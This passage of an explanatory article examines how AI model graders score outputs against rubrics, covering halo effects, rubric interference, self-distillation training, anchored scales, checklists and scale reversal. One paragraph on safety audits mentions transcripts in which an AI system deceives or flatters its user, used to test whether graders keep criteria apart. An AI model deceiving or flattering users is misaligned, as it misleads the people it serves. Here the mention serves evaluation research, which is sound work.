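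The evidence of halo is stronger for the crowd workers. Their scores also correlated highly across criteria in the original analysis of the dataset. Their agreement with the experts was only .02 on coherence and .06 on relevance. Crowd workers can evidently give four scores that provide little more information than one.

Haldar and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity, which researchers can't do with human supervisors. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they looked for features that were active more often on either the summaries experts had rated highly or those they had rated poorly. To allow for chance, they repeated the search on separate halves of the data. The two sets of features for the same criterion overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen,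 compared with 62% and 40% for different criteria.

This evidence, which doesn't depend on how harshly the models scored, suggests that their internal activity held information specific to each criterion. It doesn't show that the models used that information when scoring, and on fluency they apparently used it badly. Simple classifiers trained on the features agreed with the experts at .56 for Gemma and .60 for Qwen, while the models' own fluency scores agreed at −.42 and −.11.

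### Changing one quality at a time

Unlike correlations, an experiment can show whether an impression changed a score. In a classic 1970s experiment, students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version were more likely to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, though they had all the information they needed to judge these separately. Many believed the reverse, that these attributes had made them dislike him.

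Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo applied this approach to AI outputs in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They prompted language models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark errors. They then compared the error rates the workers reported with those from their own closer checking. The workers tended to miss factual errors, especially when an answer was assertive. Illusory halo would produce this pattern, because a confident tone would make an answer seem more accurate than it was.

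A prompt that changes an answer's tone may also change its facts, which is why the comparison with closer checking matters. Editing a finished answer gives more control. A developer could take 200 answers about insulin, write a hesitant and a confident version of each with identical medical claims, and send every version to the grader separately. If accuracy scores average 3.7 for the hesitant versions and 4.2 for the confident ones, the difference in tone changed the grader's accuracy scores by half a point. This is an error only if the rubric excludes tone from accuracy, since some rubrics reasonably penalise unjustified confidence.

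Varying several qualities one at a time would also help separate the three accounts of halo. If improving any one quality raises all the other scores, a general impression is the likely cause. If only changes in fluency affect the scores on other criteria, fluency is a salient quality. If changes in completeness and correctness affect only each other's scores, the grader probably confuses the two.

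The method suits safety audits, where true halo is likely to be high. An AI system that deceives its user in one transcript may well flatter the user too, so a correlation between those scores is weak evidence of grader error. An auditor could instead take a transcript that contains a lie, replace the lie with a truthful statement and leave the rest unchanged. The deception score should fall. If the score for flattery or harmful sexual content also falls, the grader has let the deception affect its scoring of other criteria.

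## Scoring one criterion at a time

A supervisor who completes the whole form for one worker before starting the next gives all of that worker's scores with the same person in mind. Guides to rating have long recommended scoring everyone on one quality, such as punctuality, before moving on to another, such as tact. The supervisor then compares workers on a single quality and scores each one right after scoring someone else.

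The procedure is weaker with people because the supervisor still remembers each worker and can recall a general opinion of Smith when Smith's name comes up again. A teacher who scores essays this way has to reread every essay for each criterion or rely on memory.

An easier change is to reorder the criteria on the form. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect* (2020), Kim had 11 newly trained Korean graders score 30 second-language essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They worked through the criteria in standard, reverse and random order. As a group, they showed about as much halo with the reverse order as with the standard one, and less with the random order.

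One possible explanation is that a fixed order always puts the same criterion first, so reversing the order only changes which criterion influences the rest. Position seems to affect attention. Kim cites an eye-tracking study in which graders looked longest at the leftmost criterion on the form and least at the rightmost.

The experiment was small, and its group-level measure of halo is based on how similar the criteria are in difficulty. Harsher scoring of one criterion can therefore look like a reduction in halo, as it can with Haldar and colleagues' alpha.

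### What a separate call removes

A model grader can follow the old advice more strictly than a person can, because each request can contain just the answer and one criterion. When a model scores several criteria in one reply, each word depends on the words before it, so the accuracy analysis and score it has already written can affect its clarity score.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this dependence in Qwen3-14B using the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. While the model analysed the second criterion, about 17% of its attention to criteria and analyses went to its own analysis of the first. This figure is an average over only ten samples.

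*LLM Judges as Raters* tested whether separate calls reduce halo. Six of its cheaper models rescored 125 Brazilian essays, with one call for each of the five competencies. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six models showed less halo. The test was exploratory and used student essays. The study doesn't report whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones.

### Rubric interference

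The self-distillation study uses the term "rubric interference" for any change in the verdict on one criterion that comes from the other criteria in the request. If $M(c,R)[r]$ is the grader's verdict on criterion $r$ when it judges conversation $c$ against the set of criteria $R$, a grader without interference satisfies

$$M(c,R)[r] = M(c,R')[r]$$

for any two sets $R$ and $R'$ that contain $r$. The study tests this in four ways:

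- **Expansion** compares the verdict on a criterion alone with the verdict on it in the full rubric.
- **Subsetting** compares the verdict in a small set of criteria with the verdict in a larger set that includes it.
- **Reordering** shuffles the criteria without changing them.
- **Noise injection** adds criteria from unrelated conversations, which the grader should ignore.

In the expansion test on HealthBench, 88.7% of Qwen3-32B's individual verdicts matched. It gave the same verdict on every criterion for only 36% of conversations, but that figure makes the problem look bigger than it is because each conversation had up to ten criteria. If each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so only 30% of the time.

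Interference was greater on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions whose answers get a score on a five-level scale for each criterion. Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores matched only 72% of the time, and the average gap between them grew from .20 points with two criteria to .36 with eight. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly better, at 77%. When the criteria were reordered, Qwen3-14B kept all of its scores on only 26% of samples.

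The study argues that these changes are not random noise, because each model gave the same result at least 98% of the time when an evaluation was repeated with a different random seed. But the study also reports using greedy decoding for all its evaluations, which means a model always picks the most likely next word and the seed hardly matters. If the repeats used it too, their high agreement was almost guaranteed. A better baseline would be the effect of a harmless change to the prompt, such as an extra sentence.

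Interference also differs from halo, which would pull an answer's scores together. In one example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer about business ethics for comprehension, factuality and readability. It gave 3, 3 and 4 when it scored the criteria separately and 4, 2 and 4 when it scored them jointly, so joint scoring pushed the scores further apart.

### Training a grader to ignore the other criteria

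The study's remedy is to use self-distillation to train a model to score several criteria together as it would score each one separately. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's word probabilities. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are versions of the same model.

The student first writes a joint evaluation, and a program splits it into one analysis per criterion. The teacher then processes each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt and calculates how likely each word would be. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

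$$L_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i\sum_{t\in A_i} D\left(p_t,\;q_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of word positions in the analysis of criterion $i$, and $|A|$ is the total number of positions in all the analyses. $p_t$ are the student's probabilities when the prompt contains the whole rubric, and $q_t^{(i)}$ are the teacher's when it contains only criterion $i$. $D$ measures how far apart they are. After each step, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way toward the student's, which keeps the target fairly stable.

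A second term covers the verdicts and formatting, and the teacher receives the full rubric for these. Without this term, the model lost the ability to produce a structured evaluation, and did so within tens of training steps. The method therefore corrects the reasoning that leads to a verdict and lets the verdict follow from it. Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds unrelated ones.

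The table gives the percentage of matching verdicts on HealthBench before and after training. The last two columns use another model, GPT-4.1, as the reference.

| Grader | Separate and joint match | Separate and GPT-4.1 match | Joint and GPT-4.1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 → 87.4 | 72.9 → 70.6 | 77.3 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 → 90.3 | 80.1 → 80.6 | 79.5 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 88.1 | 83.0 → 82.3 | 81.5 → 81.9 |
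| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3 → 83.0 | 70.2 → 70.0 | 72.6 → 75.5 |

Training made three of the four graders more consistent. The gains were larger on ResearchQA, where Qwen3-8B's share of samples with no changed scores rose from 22% to 59%. A version of Qwen3-14B trained only on ResearchQA also became more consistent on FLASK, a set of general instructions, so the training did more than teach it one rubric. Training helped less when the model reasoned at length before answering. In that mode, the share of ResearchQA samples with no changed scores rose from 22% to 29%, compared with 23% to 52% in the ordinary mode. This is a serious limitation because many newer graders reason first.

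The remedy trains a model to copy its separate verdicts, which weren't always better than its joint ones. Before training, the joint verdicts of Qwen3-8B and Llama matched GPT-4.1 more often than their separate verdicts did. Training made Qwen3-8B more consistent but reduced its joint agreement with GPT-4.1 by about four points. Llama's joint agreement rose by about three points even though its separate verdicts had matched GPT-4.1 less often, perhaps because the trained model wrote longer analyses. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, and the study has no human labels to show which verdicts were right.

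According to the study, however, related criteria can sometimes provide useful context. For example, a grader checking whether an answer about insulin is complete may notice a wrong dose that it would have missed when checking accuracy alone.

### Telling the grader to keep criteria apart

It would be simpler to score all the criteria together and tell the grader not to let one judgement affect another. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave four models such an instruction in *Multi-Crit*. Their benchmark contains pairs of AI responses to questions about images. Nine doctoral students had chosen the better response on one criterion at a time, as the old advice recommends, but no comparison group judged all the criteria together.

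On many pairs, the students preferred one response on some criteria and the other on the rest. The table gives each model's accuracy against the students' choices and how often it detected at least one of these trade-offs. All figures are percentages, with separate calls first and joint scoring second.

| Grader | Open-ended: accuracy | Open-ended: trade-offs noticed | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: trade-offs noticed |
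|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 38.8 | 69.8 → 63.2 | 84.4 → 58.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 → 70.4 | 62.6 → 60.7 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 78.9 → 82.6 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 → 68.8 | 64.6 → 58.7 | 80.9 → 75.6 | 83.5 → 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 → 67.1 | 66.5 → 62.6 | 73.1 → 71.0 | 75.9 → 56.9 |

The instruction wasn't enough for GPT-4o, which detected far fewer trade-offs in joint scoring, but GPT-5 did well without separate calls. Xiong and colleagues did not run joint scoring without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it helped.

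One of their examples shows how a judgement on one criterion can affect the score on another. A user asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket and a description of his hair. Response 1 answered "30s" but invented old-fashioned clothing, while Response 2 gave an age range spanning two decades. When o4-mini scored each criterion in a separate call, it preferred Response 1 for completeness and Response 2 for factual accuracy, as the students had. When it scored the criteria together, it counted the age range against Response 2 on both and overlooked the invented clothing.

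Gemini's results on open-ended tasks show why a scoring method shouldn't be judged by halo alone. Gemini identified fewer trade-offs when it scored the criteria jointly, as a halo effect would cause, but its accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

### Do separate calls make scores more accurate?

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the broadest comparison of separate and joint scoring, covering nine sets of material with human labels and about 5,000 verdicts per model. They made separate scoring their main method because earlier work recommends it for avoiding halo. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models switched from separate to joint scoring, so a positive number favours joint scoring.

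| Material | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' chemistry answers (RiceChem) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Health chatbot replies (HealthBench) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Language learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
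| Answers by ChatGPT or Reddit users (LFQA) | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-TC) | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR-PC) | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Joint scoring did better in thirteen of the 27 comparisons, separate scoring did better in eleven, and the two tied exactly in three. The two large gains on learners' essays remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After the same correction, Luna's loss on LFQA is significant in one of two tests, and Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2 in neither. Without the essays, the overall change is −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and none of these is clearly different from zero.

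The essay gains may have more to do with severity than with halo. Luna scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human labels in separate calls and 1.05 levels below with joint scoring. Joint scoring raised its accuracy on vocabulary from 12.0% to 26.0% but lowered its accuracy on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6%.

Although accuracy differed little, joint and separate scoring disagreed on 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's. But when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical joint requests for a tenth of the material, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed. More than half of the disagreement could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The runs being compared were also eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for some of the rest.

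When a yes-or-no verdict changes, the change either corrects an error or introduces one, so if accuracy stays the same, the grader has made as many corrections as new errors. Rubric interference therefore shows that a grader is inconsistent, but trusted labels are needed to tell which of its verdicts to keep. In Feuer and colleagues' check, the ranking of AI models also stayed largely the same even though scores changed.

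### The impression that comes back

Scoring each criterion in a separate call stops a grader from seeing its earlier scores, but every call still contains the same answer. If confident prose raises the accuracy score in one call, it can also raise the completeness score in the next.

The model of halo from the previous section can represent this. Split the impression $h_i$ into a part with variance $S$ that returns every time the grader reads the answer, and a part with variance $W$ that arises within a single reply. In joint scoring, both parts affect all the criteria together. In separate scoring, suppose each call produces its own version of the second part. The correlations between two criteria are then

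$$r_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\rho+S+W}{1+S+W+U} \qquad r_{\text{separate}} = \frac{\rho+S}{1+S+W+U}$$

If the true correlation is $\rho=.40$, with $S=.3$, $W=.3$ and random error $U=.4$, the observed correlation is .50 in joint scoring and .35 in separate scoring. Separate scoring reduces halo here, but the average squared error of a single score is $S+W+U=1$ in both cases.

Under these assumptions, separate scoring leaves the total error unchanged. With five criteria, the squared error in an answer's average score falls from .68 to .44, because the temporary impressions partly cancel out. But the squared error in its profile of strengths and weaknesses rises from .32 to .56, because those impressions now differ from one criterion to the next. Separate scoring therefore makes the profile less accurate, although a more accurate profile is the usual reason for using it.

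The result is different when a joint reply carries a specific mistake from one criterion to another, as o4-mini's did with the age range. A separate call for each criterion can remove the mistake, which improves both the score and the profile. Real graders probably do some of each, so a developer who wants accurate profiles has to check both methods against trusted scores on each criterion.

Multi-Crit contains some evidence that verdicts line up even in separate calls. Suppose three criteria apply, the students split two to one, and a grader judges each criterion independently with accuracy $p$. The chance that it prefers the same response on all three is

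$$p^2(1-p)+(1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$$

which can never exceed 25%. On the open-ended pairs with trade-offs, the four models missed every trade-off 34% to 37% of the time in separate calls. The comparison is rough because the number of criteria varies, and with only two criteria the limit is 50%. But the open-ended tasks average more than three criteria each, so a shared impression of the response is a plausible explanation. More calls won't remove that impression, though changing what the grader reads might.

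### What it costs

Scoring each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the cost rises much less. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, separate scoring took 4.9 times as many requests as scoring the criteria together, but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from the text the models wrote, including their reasoning, and they had to write about every criterion either way.

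The extra cost tends to grow with rubric length. For Gemini, separate scoring cost 1.33 times as much on HealthBench, where each reply had about two criteria, and 2.47 times as much on whole dialogues with ten criteria. Longer outputs should also raise the extra cost, because every request includes the full text again.

Some of that repetition is avoidable. Providers often charge less for text at the start of a prompt if a recent request began with the same text. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the answer, so Luna's requests could reuse little more than the fixed instructions. Putting the criterion last should let later requests reuse the answer as well.

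## Described scale points and checklists

A grader who scores accuracy in a separate call still has to decide what a 3 out of 5 means. The earliest rating forms, called graphic scales, gave little help. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes them as a line with numbers or adjectives along it. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found that the usual adjectives sound more negative than form designers believe, which can make raters more lenient. For example, a supervisor who thinks "average" sounds negative will rate average workers "good".

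### Building a behaviourally anchored scale

In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall published a way to replace such adjectives with examples of behaviour. The result is a behaviourally anchored rating scale, and building one takes four steps:

1. People who know the job describe incidents in which someone did it notably well or badly. For military officers, one project using this technique collected more than 3,000.
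2. The builders sort the incidents into groups and define a criterion for each group.
3. A second set of judges receives the incidents shuffled and sorts them into the criteria again. The builders drop any incident that too few judges put back where it came from. The required share is often between 50% and 75%.
4. Judges rate how good or bad each remaining incident is. The builders drop those with widely varying ratings and place the rest on the scale at their average rating.

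Suppose 20 nurses sort incidents from answers to the question about starting insulin by criterion. Eighteen put "tells her when to check her blood sugar" under safety monitoring, so it stays on the form. The nurses split evenly between safety monitoring and clarity on "mentions hypoglycaemia without explaining the word", so that incident is dropped. This step should reduce halo caused by confusing two criteria, because it removes incidents that fit both.

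A finished scale for safety monitoring might look like this:

| Score | Example of an answer at this level |
|---|---|
| 5 | Explains when to check blood sugar, how to recognise and treat a low, and when to call for help |
| 4 | Explains checking and treating lows, but not when to call for help |
| 3 | Tells her to check her blood sugar and watch for lows, without describing the symptoms |
| 2 | Tells her only to "monitor closely" |
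| 1 | Omits monitoring or calls it unnecessary |

An answer that says when to call for help but never mentions checking blood sugar doesn't match any line. The grader has to guess which example it most resembles, and their general impression of the answer can influence that guess.

Many scales for AI outputs have described points, though few of their developers go through all four steps. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on AI personalisation, has model graders compare each response with a passage withheld from the system under test. The lowest score is for a refusal or an off-base answer, the middle score for the right domain but the wrong outcome, and the highest for predicting the specific outcome. The graders have to decide how to score responses that fall between neighbouring descriptions.

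### Checklists and mixed-standard scales

With a behaviour checklist, the grader marks each listed behaviour as present or absent, or records how often it occurs, and someone else adds up the points. The grader doesn't have to find the closest example. HealthBench's rubrics are weighted checklists of this kind.

The mixed-standard scale goes further by hiding the scale from the grader. Its builders write a good, a middling and a poor example for each criterion, then shuffle the examples from all the criteria together. The grader says whether the worker is better than, worse than or about the same as each example. The three answers for a criterion can form 27 patterns, but only seven are consistent, from "better than all three" down to "worse than all three", and these seven give the score. A grader who calls a worker better than the good example and worse than the poor one has probably misread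 something, so inconsistent answers also reveal some careless grading.

Forced-choice forms are meant to make leniency harder. The grader picks which of several equally flattering statements best fits the worker, without knowing how many points each is worth.

### What the format comparisons found

The National Research Council describes a 1973 comparison in which store managers and their assistants rated 537 department store managers on two forms. One was an anchored scale. The other listed the same kinds of behaviour separately, and raters marked how often the manager showed each. Ratings on the anchored scale showed less halo and leniency and separated the criteria better. But both forms used the same criteria, which the raters had helped to write, so the study compared two ways of presenting the same material.

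*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) tested the effects of the examples and the criteria separately. Thirty graduate students rated three professors on an anchored scale, on the same scale without its examples, and on a scale whose criteria the researchers had chosen in advance. Leniency appeared on all three scales. Some evidence indicated that the carefully derived criteria reduced leniency and brought out more of the differences among professors, with or without the examples. This evidence is weak because the students rated only three professors, but it suggests that the main benefit of the method may come from working out the criteria.

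In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed three decades of research on performance ratings, which Landy said covered hundreds of articles. They concluded that changing the rating format had achieved little and proposed a moratorium on research on rating formats. They argued that psychologists should instead study how graders take in and use information about workers. They also reported that using more than five categories did not improve reliability, and that reliability dropped with fewer than three or more than nine.

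Later reviews mostly agreed. The National Research Council reports a consensus that format matters very little, provided the form clearly defines its criteria and scale points. This leaves open how much a clear form improves on a vague one.

The evidence behind the moratorium was also flawed, because researchers had mostly judged formats by halo, leniency and range restriction. All but two of the studies in Saal and colleagues' review used measures of this kind to compare formats or other treatments, such as training. Since these measures provide almost no information about accuracy, a format could have made ratings more accurate without anyone noticing.

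### Building a shared standard into the form

Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, tested a simpler form, which they call a frame-of-reference scale. For each criterion, it gives a definition and one example each of effective and ineffective behaviour. The examples aren't tied to particular scores, so the grader never has to match a worker to one exact description.

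In their field study, supervisors and subordinates rated 131 managers on an ordinary form and, in later years, 190 other managers on the new one. A statistical model divided the variation in the ratings among three sources:

| Source of variation | Ordinary form | Frame-of-reference form |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between criteria | 19% | 31% |
| General view of the supervisor or subordinates | 32% | 30% |
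| Error | 50% | 40% |

Ratings on the new form gave more information about separate criteria and contained less error. But the share of the ratings due to raters' general view of the manager, which is the part closest to halo, hardly changed.

The average correlation between criteria fell from .58 to .40 when negative correlations were treated as positive, but rose from .28 to .36 when the signs were kept. On the ordinary form, for example, stress tolerance and motivating followers correlated at −.43. Ignoring the signs makes sense for measuring overlap, since a strong negative correlation also makes one criterion predictable from another. But halo produces positive correlations, so the fall from .58 to .40 may not mean that halo decreased. The two forms also went to different managers in different years, so the form may not explain the whole difference.

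The second study measured accuracy directly. Hoffman and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to the new form, to an ordinary form that also had definitions, or to the ordinary form after training in a shared standard. The students rated two videotaped managers, and the researchers compared their ratings with an expert consensus. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average elevation error was .63 with the new form and .71 with the ordinary one. The average differential error, which concerns each manager's own strengths and weaknesses, was .20 with the new form and .24 with the ordinary one.

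The form accounted for .18 of the variation in accuracy and the training for .19 (partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size), so two printed examples per criterion helped about as much as a 45-minute training session. The students rated only two tapes and did so immediately, so the form might help less when supervisors rate months of work from memory.

Different formats may also suit different purposes. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* reports two experiments in which evaluative scales had advantages for administrative decisions and descriptive scales had advantages for helping people develop.

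### Yes/no criteria and graded scales for AI outputs

Developers of AI benchmarks often have to choose whether to ask if an answer meets a requirement or how well it does. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared yes/no verdicts with a three-level version that allowed partial credit. Three model graders' agreement with humans, measured by macro F1 (which gives each category equal weight), was .72 to .76 with two levels and .53 to .57 with three. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

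Chance alone could account for most of that gap. If the categories are equally common, random guessing scores .50 with two of them and .33 with three, a difference of .17, and the average gap in the study is about .19. Higher agreement with two categories also doesn't show that they distinguish systems as well as three do. Suppose System A fully meets a requirement on 60% of tasks and partly meets it on another 30%, while System B fully meets it on 60% and otherwise fails. With half credit for partial success, A scores 75% and B scores 60%. If partial success counts as failure, they tie at 60%. If it counts as success, A leads by 30 points.

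*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests model graders on AI agents' use of software tools, recommends keeping three levels. When its developers converted every half-credit verdict to yes or no, the new ranking of graders was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of .03). But they always converted a half to the correct answer, so the graders that gave half credit most often gained the most. That makes the conversion unfair, and the comparison doesn't show how the same graders would have done if the prompt had asked for yes or no.

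Yes/no criteria can produce good agreement. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model grader and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of .76. *BLUEX v2* (2026) tested AI models on open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Across 200 verdicts, two human reviewers had a kappa of .82 with each other, and the model grader had a kappa of .69 with one reviewer and .64 with the other.

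Neither study tried a graded scale on the same answers, so the agreement may come from easy requirements. People don't always agree well on yes/no items. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human graders of student answers agreed no more clearly on yes/no criteria than on criteria with wider scales. Their total scores were more stable than many of the separate verdicts. These results come from students' work, but total scores for AI outputs should also be more stable when errors on different items partly cancel.

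#### Leniency moves to the cutoff

A yes/no checklist doesn't remove differences in severity, because each grader still decides how much is enough for a yes. In *BLUEX v2*, the model's errors tended to be lenient. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model graders were stricter than human experts. When the experts said that an answer failed an item, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also rejected many items that the experts accepted. The paper suggests that the models and the experts treated partly met items differently. A criterion that says "names at least two symptoms of low blood sugar" leaves less room for such differences than "explains the symptoms".

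Graded scales have the same problem at every step. On all seven datasets with graded criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, LLM graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of them, every LLM grader gave lower scores on average than the people did. The people used each benchmark's own instructions, while the LLMs used rewritten rubrics, so the LLMs may have missed unwritten conventions.

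Rounding also added to the gap. On the language learners' essays, 46.8% of the average human scores fell halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. This raised the human labels by about .23 levels on average, roughly a fifth of the 1.28 levels by which GPT-5.6 Luna scored below them.

Scale length matters too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that models and humans agreed most on 0 to 5 and least on 0 to 10. This fits Landy and Farr's advice reasonably well, although the best scale varied between benchmarks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the scale alone could shift a grader's average error by up to 0.93 points out of 7, but that the choice of model usually had a larger effect.

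#### Telling good systems apart

A checklist works best when the system being rated plainly fails some items. *Autorubric* had two model graders apply 931 criteria to each of three AI research systems. Agreement between the graders (kappa) was .65 for the weakest system and .40 for the best, and only .31 on the best system's most important criteria. A developer comparing two strong systems therefore has to rely on the verdicts that graders agree on least.

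Part of this drop may come from the way kappa corrects for chance agreement. If two graders each say yes half the time and agree on 85% of verdicts, kappa is .70. If each says yes 90% of the time, the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only .17, because they would agree on most verdicts by chance. The best system probably met more criteria, so its lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that graders made more mistakes about it.

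### Specific criteria, general criteria and clearer wording

A general criterion, such as accuracy, applies to every answer, while an item-specific one, such as "addresses her fear of needles", applies to one question. Specific criteria leave the grader less to interpret, but someone has to write them for each task, and they can't cover strengths or faults that the writer didn't foresee. The National Research Council raised a similar objection to long lists of job tasks, which may draw graders' attention to trivial things. It cites a study in which infantrymen spent less than half their working time on the technical tasks they had trained for.

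It is hard to tell how much specific criteria help, because they are usually also yes/no criteria. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 1-to-5 scales for both general and specific criteria. It tested seven model graders on news summaries with general criteria and on BiGGen-Bench, where every question has its own description of each score. The graders' average rank correlation with human scores was .34 on the summaries and .36 on BiGGen-Bench. The answers and human graders also differed between the two, which could hide a real benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

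Clearer wording can make graders agree with one another without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model graders apply rubrics made up of short clauses. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the clauses the graders disagreed about most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) was .069 higher than with the original rubric. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered.

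Agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (estimate −.007, 95% interval −.037 to .021). On health conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither agreement with experts nor agreement among the graders clearly improved. Simply presenting the rubric as a list of clauses slightly lowered agreement among the graders on the summaries (from .577 to .556) and on the health conversations (from .375 to .358).

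Smith and Kendall's third step might have prevented this result. In that step, a second group of people judges whether an example means what its authors intended. In Han and Kim's procedure, the editing model set the meaning of a disputed clause without access to any human scores. The graders could then agree on that meaning even if the experts had understood the clause differently.

### Counting errors in translations

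Researchers in machine translation often count errors instead of giving a grade. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, a grader marks each error in a translation and records its type and seriousness. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators apply it to systems from an annual translation competition, typically counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The resulting ranking differed considerably from one based on crowd workers' overall grades, and it put human translations clearly ahead of machine translations. These results may be due as much to the use of professionals as to the format.

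Full error marking is slow and needs expert graders. In 2024 Tom Kocmi and colleagues proposed a shorter version, Error Span Annotation, in which graders mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type, then give an overall score. They found it faster and cheaper than full error marking, with similar quality.

Someone else can check a marked error in an AI answer, such as "the second paragraph gives the wrong dose", in a way they can't check an accuracy score of 3. A long answer has more room for errors than a short one, so error totals need some care. Marking errors doesn't prevent halo. The crowd workers in the study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo were marking errors, and they still missed factual mistakes in assertive answers.

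### Reversing the scale

Anyone who uses a described scale assumes that graders follow the descriptions and treat the numbers as labels. Kim and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back. A grader that follows the descriptions should give the same result as before.

Model graders also vary between identical runs, so Kim and colleagues repeated the normal scale for comparison. The table shows how often six of the graders gave a news summary exactly the same score.

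| Grader | Normal scale twice | Normal and reversed scales |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |

Across five benchmarks and seven graders, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them, so the numbers clearly had some influence. But a grader that ignored the descriptions and repeated its old numbers would match itself only where it had given a 3. Agreement in the table is much higher than that, which suggests that these graders mostly followed the descriptions.

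Some of the changes may also be mistakes in using the reversed scale, which is unusual. In a check on part of the summaries, GPT-4o mini was slightly less consistent when it used the reversed scale twice (86.6%) than when it used the normal one twice (90.2%). The study had no human comparison group, so people might do no better.

Reversal usually had less effect when the grader could check an answer against something. Six of the seven graders were steadiest when rating whether a summary was consistent with its article and least steady when rating its coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, was least steady on consistency.

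Rankings of AI systems were more stable than individual scores. On BiGGen-Bench, five graders ranked the systems identically in both directions, but GPT-4o mini's two rankings correlated at only .29. Averaging the two directions usually improved agreement with human labels over a single run. But across the 20 combinations of grader and benchmark checked, it never clearly beat both alternatives, each of which ran one direction twice, so much of the gain may come from averaging two runs.

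### Whether format matters more for AI graders

These results contradict the appraisal finding less than they seem to. Format can change how leniently models grade and how much they agree with one another, but the evidence that it brings them closer to human experts is much weaker. Han and Kim's rewriting had no detectable effect on agreement with experts, and most of the advantage that yes/no verdicts showed in *ResearchRubrics* could come from having fewer categories.

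The exceptions suggest that a bad format can make ratings noticeably worse. In Han and Kim's test on health conversations, HealthBench's official grading prompt had a macro F1 of .619 against the physicians' verdicts, .062 lower than the original rubric in a direct comparison. The National Research Council's condition about clear definitions allows for such differences.

There is also reason to expect format to matter more for AI outputs. The National Research Council describes research suggesting that supervisors use what they see to judge general traits, such as maturity or initiative, and then remember those judgements. A supervisor who later fills in a behaviour checklist may be inferring the behaviour from the trait, so a more detailed form can't recover what the supervisor has forgotten. When a checklist asks a model grader whether an answer says when to call for help, the grader can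 look for that sentence in the text. A detailed form should therefore help most with criteria that the grader can check this way, and least with qualities such as coherence, which the grader must judge from the whole answer even when the form describes them carefully.

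## Rankings, paired comparisons and forced distributions

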